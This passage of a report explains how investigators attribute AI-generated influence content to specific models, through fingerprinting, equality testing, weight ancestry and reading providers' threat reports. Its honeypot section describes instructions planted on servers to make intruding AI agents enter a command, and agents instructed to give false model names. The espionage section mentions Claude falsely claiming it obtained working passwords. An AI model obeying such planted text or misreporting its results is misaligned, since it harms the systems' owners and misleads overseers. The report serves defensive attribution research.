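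Gemma's result is hard to reconcile with the assumption, because Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the human ones, even though AI had evidently written at least some of the CopyCop articles. Icard and colleagues treat this as consistent with Gemma having no part in the operation. By the same reasoning, the results for Mistral and Zephyr would implicate both. A simpler explanation is that the models have different editing tendencies and respond differently to the subjects, quotations and tone in the two collections. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in several ways, including authorship and purpose.

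The differences were also small. An article's collection accounted for only about 2% of the variation in average similarity scores, which is enough to compare thousands of articles but not to tell which model wrote any one of them.

A stronger test would include texts of known origin. Using the leaked checklist, an investigator could give each candidate model the same press articles and the same ten instructions, then put the results through all seven rewriting models. If Llama's articles produced the pattern in the table and Mistral's did not, that would be evidence for Llama. Without this comparison, nobody knows what pattern either model's writing should produce.

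Recorded Future's evidence about Dougan's software and statements therefore remains the main reason to suspect Llama 3. The rewriting test adds a little support, since Llama could have failed it and did not. Together they make it likely that CopyCop ran open-weight models on its own servers, and plausible that at least one was a Llama 3 model. They do not rule out Mistral or establish that the operation used Dolphin or Lexi.

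Others can easily drop such caution when they repeat a finding. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that CopyCop "uses Meta's Llama 3 AI models".

### Image and video generators

Pictures sometimes show what type of generator made them. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) examines a portrait from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website that uses a generative adversarial network. The earring and background have the usual flaws, and the teeth and eyes face a different way from the rest of the head. A network of this type can produce only the kind of subject in its training pictures, so one trained on faces cannot produce a street riot. Diffusion models, a newer type of generator, can depict almost anything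 a user describes. An AI-generated picture of a riot is therefore more likely to come from a diffusion model, but many products use such models.

To narrow the choice further, investigators can train a classifier on sample pictures from each candidate generator, much as they do with text. Generators can leave faint regularities in the pixels that people do not notice. Here too, a classifier trained on ten generators may assign a picture to one of them with a high score when an eleventh made it. A score of "99%" for one generator applies to a single picture and does not mean that the classifier is right 99 times in 100, especially not on pictures that a social network has cropped and compressed. Some investigators also try to recreate a picture with the generator they suspect. Success shows that the generator can make such pictures, but several others probably can as well.

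A provenance record or a watermark is usually better evidence, provided the picture still has one. Even so, a company's detector can miss pictures made by its own model. Indicator describes a test in which Reuters cropped 40 images from Meta AI to between a third and a half of their original size, and Meta's detector failed to identify 22 of them. Cropping is common in influence operations, which often place a picture inside a fake news broadcast or under a stolen logo. Software faults can also cause errors. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Google's SynthID check seemed to repeat its verdict on the first file in a chat after somebody uploaded a different one. Google has since fixed the fault, but it is a good reason to test each file in a new session and to test a file of known origin as well.

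A single video may need to be attributed to several models. In one Russian operation that OpenAI described, the operators used ChatGPT to write a script in Russian and split it into two-sentence pieces. They also had it translate the script into French and write a video prompt for each piece, apparently for other companies' models. Identifying the video generator would not have revealed ChatGPT's role. An investigator should examine the script, the pictures and the voice separately, and check more than one scene.

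Identifying the model that produced one item may reveal little about the rest of a campaign, as Operation Overload shows. This Russian operation, also known as Matryoshka, sends false stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers to waste their time. According to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of research with Reset Tech, the operation produced nearly 600 different pieces of false content and over 700 emails after September 2024. It impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. Some of the material was AI-generated and some was deceptively edited, so even a certain match between one picture and one generator would not show where most of it came from.

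Linking a post to Operation Overload also takes different evidence from linking it to a model. To identify the operation's posts, ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, relied on account creation dates, AI voice-overs, stolen logos, contact with suspected bot networks, and QR codes or puzzle pieces in the pictures. Thousands of unconnected people may use the same image generator, so knowing the generator would add little to that evidence. Investigators also can't assume that the operation still uses the same tools. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) describes it as active again since June 2026, this time targeting state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin.

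## Testing a live account or service to identify its model

When an operation's account replies to comments or its website has a chat window, an investigator can put the same questions to the account or chatbot and to a set of known models, then compare the answers. Published text contains only what the operator asked for, and several models may write a short news article in much the same way. Their answers to an unusual question, such as one that mixes three languages, can differ more.

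Suppose the Lakeside Courier's website has a chatbot that answers readers' questions about the lithium mine. Asking the chatbot which model it is provides only weak evidence. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could name themselves correctly and that many gave the name of another company's model. SOLAR, an open-weight model, answered that it was GPT-3. Such errors usually arise because developers trained the model on another model's output. An operator can also supply a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

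A proper test has five steps:

1. Choose questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt.
2. Put the questions to every candidate model many times, under varied system prompts and settings, to learn how much its answers vary.
3. Use a separate set of answers to decide how close a match has to be.
4. Question the target several times, in separate sessions.
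5. Name the best match only if it is close enough, and otherwise report that the model is unknown.

Without the last step, the test would always pick one of its candidates, just as a classifier does with published text.

### Eight questions

LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues' tool, sends a model eight questions. They started with about 50 and searched for the combination that worked best. Some were about the model's training, since even invented answers differ from model to model. Others were about who created the model or about moral issues, such as whether racism is wrong. There were also requests for dangerous instructions, to see how the model refused, and prompts that mixed languages.

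A small neural network then compares the eight answers with what it has learned about each candidate. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models, each with a different combination of system prompt and settings. In tests on system prompts and settings not used in training, the network picked the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mainly because the network confused it with close relatives such as Smaug, a version of Llama that another company had trained further.

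A second version stores a fingerprint for each model, so an investigator can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added afterwards. An extra classifier judged whether a model was in the collection, and was right about 82% of the time. That error rate is a serious weakness when companies release new models every month.

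### Checking a named model

Sometimes the investigator only needs to check one model. A service may advertise that it runs Llama, for example, or a leaked invoice may name a product. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy of the model. They then test whether both sets could have come from the same source. The measure is

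difference = *R* + *S* − 2*B*

where *R* is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, *S* is the average similarity between two of the service's answers, and *B* is the average similarity between a reference answer and a service answer. The similarity of two answers is based on how many positions hold the same character in both. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages should be about equal and the difference should be close to zero.

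Suppose that *R* is 0.12, *S* is 0.14 and *B* is 0.10, which gives a difference of 0.06. To test whether chance could explain this, a program randomly splits all the answers into two groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 4 of the 1,000 splits give a difference of 0.06 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%, at a false positive rate of 5%. It always detected the substitution of a different model, except between closely related Llama models, where it detected about three quarters of swaps.

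In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, spending no more than a dollar on each audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed significantly from those produced with Meta's published parameters. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 does.

If the test finds a difference from the claimed model, it does not show the cause. The service may be running another model, or it may have compressed the right one to save money or added a system prompt. Passing does not prove that the service runs the claimed model, because the result covers only the prompts that the investigator tried. A dishonest service might also recognise test questions and send them to the model it claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents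 a test whose questions form no detectable pattern.

Substitution also matters for attribution when operators buy access through resellers. OpenAI's API is not directly available in Russia, Iran or China, but unofficial services there sell what they say are the same models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined such services with both LLMmap and equality testing, and the identity check failed in 45.83% of the fingerprint tests. An operator may therefore honestly record in its files that it used GPT-5 when another model produced the output.

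### Hidden instructions and changing models

A long system prompt can influence an answer more than a short question does. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, reduce this problem by building the test around the target's own answers. A language model first writes a question that suits the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The investigator then makes three comparisons:

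- Every candidate answers the same question as the target.
- Every candidate receives the first part of the target's answer and continues it. The investigator compares the continuation with what the target actually wrote.
- The target and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange in front of them.

A long passage of the target's own writing puts each candidate in nearly the same position as the target, which makes the hidden instructions matter less. Each comparison combines similarity in meaning with the overlap in short phrases:

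overlap = phrases in both answers / phrases in either answer

The candidate with the highest total is the best match. Li and colleagues put 12 models behind 18 system prompts and tried to identify each model from a list of 27. For comparison, they ran LLMmap, equality testing and ZeroPrint. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measures how a model's answers change when the investigator replaces words in a question with similar ones.

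| Method | Right model ranked first |
|---|---|
| AdaptPrint with three starting questions | 80.6% |
| AdaptPrint with one starting question | 56.0–65.7% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% |
| Model equality testing | 7.5% |

The older methods were at a disadvantage here because their reference answers all came from models with one general system prompt. With references from many system prompts and only 12 candidates, AdaptPrint reached 87.0% and LLMmap 57.4%, still far below the 95% LLMmap had reached in its developers' own test. Equality testing did badly partly because it often gave many candidates the same score.

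AdaptPrint can also return "none of these". It accepts the best match only if its score beats the runner-up's by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more models that are not on the list, but also more correct matches.

A much simpler method needs only one message. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 by instinct. A classifier trained on the numbers and patterns that each model favours identified the right model 92.7% of the time among 51 candidates, including recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With four answers, accuracy rose to 97.1%, and every remaining error confused two models from the same developer. But the classifier has no "unknown" option, and the study did not control for system prompts. The Courier's chatbot might also refuse the request because it has nothing to do with mining,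 and an account on X could not fit 294 numbers into an ordinary post.

All these methods work best when one model gives every answer, but some services choose a model for each question based on its subject or cost. Li and colleagues ask only two consecutive questions on one topic per round, which makes a switch between models less likely but does not rule it out. An investigator should analyse each session separately before combining the results, because a mixture of two models' answers may resemble a third model's. Investigators can also use equality testing to check whether a service's answers on Monday differ from its answers on Friday.

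An operation may also use one model to draft each reply, another to translate it, and an employee to edit it or take over when a conversation becomes awkward. The test then measures the combined output, which may not match any candidate model.

### A test that worked only in development

A study of token counts shows how easily a fingerprinting method can look better than it is. Many services report how many tokens each prompt contained, because they charge by the token. If two models divide text into tokens in the same way, their counts should match, apart from a fixed number of tokens added by any hidden instructions. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether matching counts could reveal that two services ran models from the same family.

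Chen sent 30 texts to both services in a pair and calculated the difference between their token counts for each text. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If one service reports 12, 30 and 41 tokens for three texts and the other reports 19, 37 and 48, the difference is always 7 and the score is 1. If the last count were 50, the score would be two thirds.

On the 12 pairs used to develop the test, every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and no other pair scored above 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 and then tested 12 new pairs.

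| | Development pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that gave a usable measurement | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs recognised | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Different-family pairs correctly rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Half of the new pairs were unusable because services limited the number of requests, refused them under account rules or left out the token counts. Among the rest, the test missed a pair of Qwen models and a pair of DeepSeek models. In both pairs, the difference in token counts varied from text to text, which had not happened in the development pairs. The score shows whether two services prepare and count text in the same way, which models with the same family name do not always do.

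The estimate is based on only four same-family pairs, so the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%. The result is still useful because Chen fixed the threshold beforehand and recorded failed measurements as missing. Counting them as "different" would have made the test appear to reject all six unrelated pairs correctly, although it had measured only two of them. Chen also points out that anyone who repairs the method will need to test it on pairs that have not been used before.

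### Tracing the ancestry of downloaded weights

Identifying the model behind a service is a different task from finding out which model it descends from. The second task arises when an operator has retrained and renamed an open-weight model. If police seize the operator's server or somebody leaks the files, investigators can examine the model's weights (parameters) directly. A modified copy keeps much of the original's weights, while independently trained models have very different ones. Shao and colleagues cite research in which methods that compared weights recognised derived models almost perfectly, and methods that used only the models' answers were less reliable.

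*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap, an identification tool, to rank the possible parents of 22 models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 cases and in the top three in 11. An ancestry test has to recognise what Smaug, for example, has in common with the Llama model it came from, but a good identification tool has to tell the two apart.

Better ancestry tests look for that shared behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests statistically whether two models' outputs are similar enough to suggest that one descends from the other. In 12 tests on two modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B, AdaptPrint ranked the original model first 8 times.

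Matching weights are strong evidence of where a model came from, but they do not implicate the company that released the original, since anyone could have downloaded it. Finding a model on an operator's server also does not show that it wrote a particular post. Investigators need logs or saved outputs to establish that.

### Decoy servers for AI agents

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands and carry out a task over many steps. When an agent attacks a computer system, the defender cannot question it but can control what it finds there. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers to find out how many intruders were agents.

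They used two tests. The first was an instruction, planted in the server's text, for any language model reading it to enter an odd command. An ordinary attack program would ignore the instruction, but an agent might follow it. A curious human might follow it too, so the second test measured response time. In trials, agents based on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, much faster than a person can read and type. Response time alone would not have been enough, because most ordinary attack programs were just as fast.

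In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov judged eight to be potential agents because they responded to the planted text. One of the eight had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three that had passed both tests.

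With eight million attempts, a false positive rate of one in a million could account for all eight detections. Nobody has measured the actual rate. An ordinary program is very unlikely to enter the unusual command by accident, so the most likely false positives are people who entered it deliberately. The servers may also have missed many agents, because they did not count agents that ignored the planted message. Developers have since trained models to resist such messages, which makes a low count even weaker evidence that agents are rare.

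Newer decoys are also designed to identify the model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes services built to offer fake passwords and keys only to visitors who first complete an ordinary-looking step, such as writing a note to explain a change. A classifier compares the note with samples from known models. The services also request the model's name during the connection. In laboratory tests with 15 candidate models, the combined evidence identified the right one about 90% of the time. When agents had instructions to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the models.

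The same decoys can identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. One clue is how long the harness waits before it abandons a slow command. In 92% of runs, fixed rules based on such clues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use.

Direct evidence is better than testing when an attacker leaves it behind. *Say Shibboleth* describes a real campaign in which Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, Unit 42, found session logs and configuration files that the attacker had exposed by mistake. The files named the model, DeepSeek, and the harness, Hermes Agent.

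### Permission and contact with suspects

Pasquini and colleagues ran LLMmap only on applications they controlled, and wrote that others should get explicit permission from an application's owner. Someone investigating a covert operation can seldom ask for permission. Asking a public chatbot a few ordinary questions is the least risky approach, although the service's terms may forbid automated testing. Trying to extract hidden instructions or get past a login is riskier and may break laws against unauthorised access. Some decoys go further and run code on the attacker's machine, which *Say Shibboleth* describes as a form of hacking back.

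Contacting a social media account carries other risks. Many platforms forbid fake accounts, so an investigator who poses as a supporter may break the same rule as the operation. A message can also alert the operator, who may then delete the posts, so the investigator should archive them before making contact. The account may also belong to a real person. LLMmap's questions include requests for dangerous instructions, and sending one to a stranger could frighten them or get the investigator reported. Innocuous questions on the account's usual subject are safer, and AdaptPrint's results suggest they can also identify a model.

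## Using AI companies' threat reports as evidence

An AI provider can look up what a customer asked and what the model answered, whereas an outsider who questions a chatbot can only infer which model is behind it. Several providers publish some of their findings in threat reports, which are often the only evidence of how an operation used a hosted model. Readers cannot see the underlying records, so they have to work out which claims they can check and which depend on the company's word.

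### How a provider finds an operation

Providers run classifiers on prompts and answers to look for signs of prohibited use, but many of the requests that operations make are harmless in themselves. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A real newspaper's request to shorten an article about a lithium mine would look just like the Lakeside Courier's.

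A provider can see more of the context by looking across many conversations. *Clio*, a 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one way to do this. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, and a program groups similar summaries so that staff can see what people use Claude for. Anthropic used the system to find a network of accounts that were writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. Influence operations also repeat themselves. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, some operators reused nearly identical instruction files across hundreds of sessions, and one in Kenya asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets.

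Investigators also look for details that link accounts to each other or to activity elsewhere, such as a shared phone number, payment card or internet address. In one case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI found that the group of accounts this one belonged to overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking.

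Many investigations start with a tip. OpenAI began looking into "Stop News", a Russian operation, after reading a 2024 Meta threat report that contained indicators, meaning published details such as domains or account names that let others find the same operation. Meta also supplied the lead that exposed the articles by the fictitious Dr Godsin. Anthropic's case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian operations. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes the ChatGPT and Claude invoices that the project had obtained.

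Staff then read the conversations, search the internet for the text and decide whether to ban the accounts. Anthropic relies on open-source research, other companies' data and public reporting to learn what happens after an operation goes live. A claim about what somebody typed into Claude is therefore based on different evidence from a claim about who read the result, even when both are in the same paragraph of a report.

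### The privacy cost

A provider has to monitor everyone to find a few operations. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations in a week, and 10,000 of them belong to operations. A classifier that catches 90% of those, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, flags 9,000 conversations correctly and about 100,000 innocent ones. Staff who read every flagged conversation would read about 11 innocent ones for each one that belonged to an operation. Some of the innocent conversations would be about an illness, a divorce or a criminal charge.

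Summaries reduce how much staff have to read, but a program still processes the conversations. Before banning anyone, staff also have to go beyond the anonymous summary, trace the activity to an account and read enough of it to justify the ban. Threat reports show how much staff can see by then. In a fraud case from Cambodia, OpenAI had evidence from users who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Staff could see those questions because they had access to everything in the accounts, and the same access would expose a journalist's notes or a dissident's plans.

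Investigations also depend on providers keeping records. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if they were flagged for violations. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not store their prompts, which protects confidential work but leaves investigators little to search if an operation is discovered later.

The public cannot judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile without knowing how often the monitoring is wrong. Neither OpenAI's February 2026 report nor its June report gives the number of innocent users its systems flagged or accounts it banned by mistake.

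### Matching prompts to public posts

The most convincing parts of a threat report connect a private record to something that anyone can look up. One case in OpenAI's February report concerns Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A ChatGPT user linked to the network generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One short comment might match by coincidence, but six from the same batch are very unlikely to. Texts from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts, two of which quoted the other two. The posts looked like separate people responding to each other, but one ChatGPT user had generated all four.

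The most-viewed of the six tweets had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. This is reasonable, since all the tweets came from one prompt, but six tweets is a small sample. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers and its tweet had roughly 2,600 times as many views, so other factors probably mattered too.

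Anthropic found a similar match in September. A post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, was identical to text that Claude had generated. The match is strong evidence that the post passed through Claude. Anthropic linked to an archived copy, so readers can confirm that the post exists, but they cannot see Claude's version or when Claude wrote it. The order matters because a user can also paste a published post into Claude, ask for corrections and get the same text back. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identifier, which dates this one to 28 February 2026, but only Anthropic can date the text in its logs.

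One matching post also reveals little about the rest of an outlet's work. Anthropic found one exact match on a Telegram channel associated with Sputnik Moldova, with about 2,000 views, and slightly different headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti. It could not determine what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude. Small edits do not necessarily prevent a match. OpenAI recognised an article on an Argentinian site that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version except that somebody had removed the dashes.

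#### A campaign written without ChatGPT

Text matching couldn't be used on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, because its posts did not come from OpenAI's models. The evidence came from comparing a plan that ChatGPT had refused to help with and a status report that the same user later asked it to polish. The plan had six elements, and the report covered five of the same topics, including immigration, the cost of living and Takaichi's alleged links to the far right. The report also claimed that the operation had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont".

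OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag from late October onwards. The posts included cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about American tariffs, two of the topics in the report. One account on Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork, had made all its posts on 27 October, the day somebody created a YouTube channel for the same campaign. In November a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same cartoons, and the YouTube channel used both versions.

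The hashtag is good evidence because it was rare. The user could have noticed someone else's campaign and taken credit for it in a report to superiors, but the earlier plan makes that much less likely. The match therefore connects the user to the campaign, though it doesn't show which model made the cartoons.

The same user described older operations, and some of those matches are weaker. In one prompt, the user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a hoax in October 2023, and OpenAI found that an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee had posted an obituary that August. But the hoax was already public, so anyone could have described it. OpenAI did not attribute the X account to a particular operation.

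### The Breakout Scale and "Dark Clark"

OpenAI and Anthropic use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation has spread. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The batches of 50 Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond its own community on each | The French agency's 70 news sites |
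| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Rybar comments |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Dr Godsin's articles |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases here |

The rating depends on the furthest point an operation reached, so a higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put the Godsin operation at the low end of Category 4 because African news sites had published its articles, although its most-followed Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. OpenAI kept Rybar in Category 3, despite its far larger following, because it had not seen mainstream outlets repeat Rybar's content. The scale also does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind.

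Companies rate their own cases on the scale, and not always consistently. Anthropic rated a Malaysian operation Category 2 because it used several platforms without reaching genuine communities. It rated the pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. By the scale's definitions, the Bangladesh case also looks more like Category 2. Readers should therefore check the reasons for ratings before comparing them.

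In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to a Russian operation in Latin America. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. Most campaigns that OpenAI tracks rate 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The evidence of impact included fact-checks and official denials. In March, Lupa Media debunked a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit people to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, a fake recording of a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

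The public fact-check and denial show that the stories spread widely enough to worry somebody, but not that a Russian group was behind them. That attribution depends on OpenAI's records, in which the operatives discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center. OpenAI inferred from these conversations that the group controlled the center and was not merely watching it.

ChatGPT's contribution was smaller than the rating might suggest. The operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk reported that they also used it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. But much of the center's published work was original research by local employees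 who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Category 5 rating therefore describes the reach of the whole operation, not just of the material made with ChatGPT.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

OpenAI usually organises a case by who was behind it, what they did, what they generated and what effect it had. Anthropic's September report is similarly detailed but covers more kinds of misuse in one document. It describes nine influence operations, along with surveillance and weapons cases, and usually explains how each investigation began. Both companies name organisations when they think the evidence is good enough, and both publish examples that readers can compare with public posts.

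Google's reports are often organised by country or technique. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which the Google Threat Intelligence Group published in January 2025, looked at how government-backed hackers and influence operators used Gemini. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operators. Proportions like this show the overall pattern of the activity Google detected better than a few selected cases do. However, they are harder to check, because readers cannot trace a percentage to particular posts.

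Google's evidence is easier to test when the AI use is built into malicious software. In November 2025 it described PROMPTSTEAL, a program that prompted a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for it. Ukraine's cyber-emergency team had already described the same program under another name. A researcher with a copy of the program can see which model it contacts without needing any provider's logs. Because Google also runs YouTube, it could in principle trace a campaign from a prompt to an uploaded video without another company's help. But its regular bulletin on channels removed for coordinated influence operations usually gives only the number of channels, the country and the subject.

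When operators use more than one provider, no company has the complete record. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about a person who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier misuse. The operator was using Claude to write tweets that praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart, and instructed it to make them look spontaneous. The same person used an identical template to advertise shops.

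Anthropic knew where to look because of OpenAI's tip, but its own logs were new evidence, so the case is stronger than if one company had repeated the other's finding. The evidence still did not establish who was paying for the operation. Anthropic thought it plausible that the operation was aligned with the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence of government involvement and did not identify the organisation responsible. It also wrote that the activity failed to reach or influence any real people, but a provider cannot know this from its own records and a search for public reactions, since people can read a tweet without responding to it.

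### A checklist for readers

A single report can contain both well-supported claims and mere repetition of what an operator wrote. Five checks help to separate them.

1. Look for exact matches between generated text and public posts. A match is most useful if the report gives the wording, a link or archived copy, and the time of both versions. Several matches from one batch are better than one, and a rare phrase is better than a common one.
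2. See whether the indicators allow someone else to continue the investigation. A domain, account name or unusual hashtag does, while a statement that the operation used "multiple platforms" does not. Finding the same accounts confirms that they exist, but it does not confirm that they used the company's model.
3. Note the stated confidence for each claim separately. Anthropic had high confidence that one operation was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but could not confirm that the testimony it prepared had reached the United Nations. Words like "likely" usually come without a percentage, so one company's "likely" may not equal another's.
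4. Separate what the company observed from what the operator boasted about. A dashboard in the Malaysian operation recorded millions of views and likes, but the figures came from the operator's own software. The user behind the Takaichi campaign claimed that a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. The second figure is somewhat more believable, because staff have little reason to invent poor results.
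5. Read what the company looked for and did not find. OpenAI found no sign in Africa of the on-the-ground work that a user had described in a sales pitch for Rybar. This does not prove that the work never happened, but it should stop readers from treating the pitch as a record of events.

A company may be able to confirm only part of what a user claims. The user in the Takaichi case also said that operators had filed thousands of abusive complaints to get X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a government critic. OpenAI confirmed that the account was restricted on 29 November 2025 and that fake copies of it appeared in search results. It could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, so it could not show that they had caused the restriction.

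### Criticisms and replies

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Case counts by country would therefore reflect what the company detected and selected more than which countries misuse AI most. The selection can also make a product look safer than it is. Anthropic reported that, except in one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Only Anthropic can check whether that was because its safeguards worked, because few offenders had access or because it did not detect the misuse.

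A company could reasonably decline to publish every case, because doing so would expose users who turned out to be innocent and bury the important findings. The choice of cases is also less predictable than critics might expect. Anthropic's report implicates UAE officials, a French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company, as well as Russia and Iran. But if companies regularly published totals of investigations, bans and successful appeals, readers could judge the selection more easily without anyone being identified.

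#### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Critics also object that reports contain too few indicators. The best-known dispute concerns Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. The report did not name the victims or include any domains, internet addresses or file signatures. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the lack of indicators, without which other organisations could not search their own systems for the same attackers and outsiders could not test the attribution. The 80–90% figure was even harder to check because it depended on private logs and on how Anthropic divided an attack into tasks.

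This criticism has partial answers. The attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available tools, whose file signatures would also have matched many unrelated users. Naming victims could have harmed them, and Anthropic said it had informed the affected organisations and the authorities. The report also included facts that did not fit the image of an unstoppable AI hacker, such as Claude claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. But none of this explains why Anthropic could not publish the attackers' internet addresses, or say why it withheld them.

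Anthropic's later reporting is better. Its September 2026 report lists domains or malware names for several intrusions. Microsoft had already described in July how the attackers in one of them stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. Other defenders can use those details and compare the two companies' accounts, but the details do not make the November 2025 attribution any easier to verify.

The October 2026 report on the seven fake Iranian journalists has a similar gap. OpenAI said that about a dozen outlets ran their articles and that one had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but it did not name any of the outlets, as Antoniuk pointed out. Withholding the names spares editors who were deceived, but it prevents readers from checking OpenAI's count of the articles or seeing whether the outlets corrected them.

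#### Records that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders cannot read the prompts, even when a report includes a long list of indicators. They have to trust that the company copied the prompts accurately, did not leave out context and connected the right accounts. People accused in a report cannot inspect the records either. The International Burke Institute, which ChatGPT users in Russia had promoted, disputed *Le Monde*'s coverage of OpenAI's findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute's statement did not address UNICEF's denial that the institute was a partner. Anyone can weigh UNICEF's denial as evidence, but neither the institute nor its critics can examine the ChatGPT accounts.

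Companies have good reasons not to publish whole conversations, which may contain personal information about targets and bystanders. Independent evidence can partly make up for what they withhold. In the Godsin case, Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, according to the newspaper Vanguard, and described the network as originating in Russia. Meta's records of account managers and logins are separate from OpenAI's record of prompts. The invoices that All Eyes on Wagner obtained are also separate from Anthropic's logs. A reader should still check who told whom, because two companies that rely on the same tip may appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

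#### Commercial interest

AI companies benefit from appearing vigilant, and they may also benefit when a threat seems serious enough to justify the laws they want. After Anthropic's November 2025 report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta also had an interest in the dispute, because it competed with Anthropic and released open-weight models. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not show that a claim is false.

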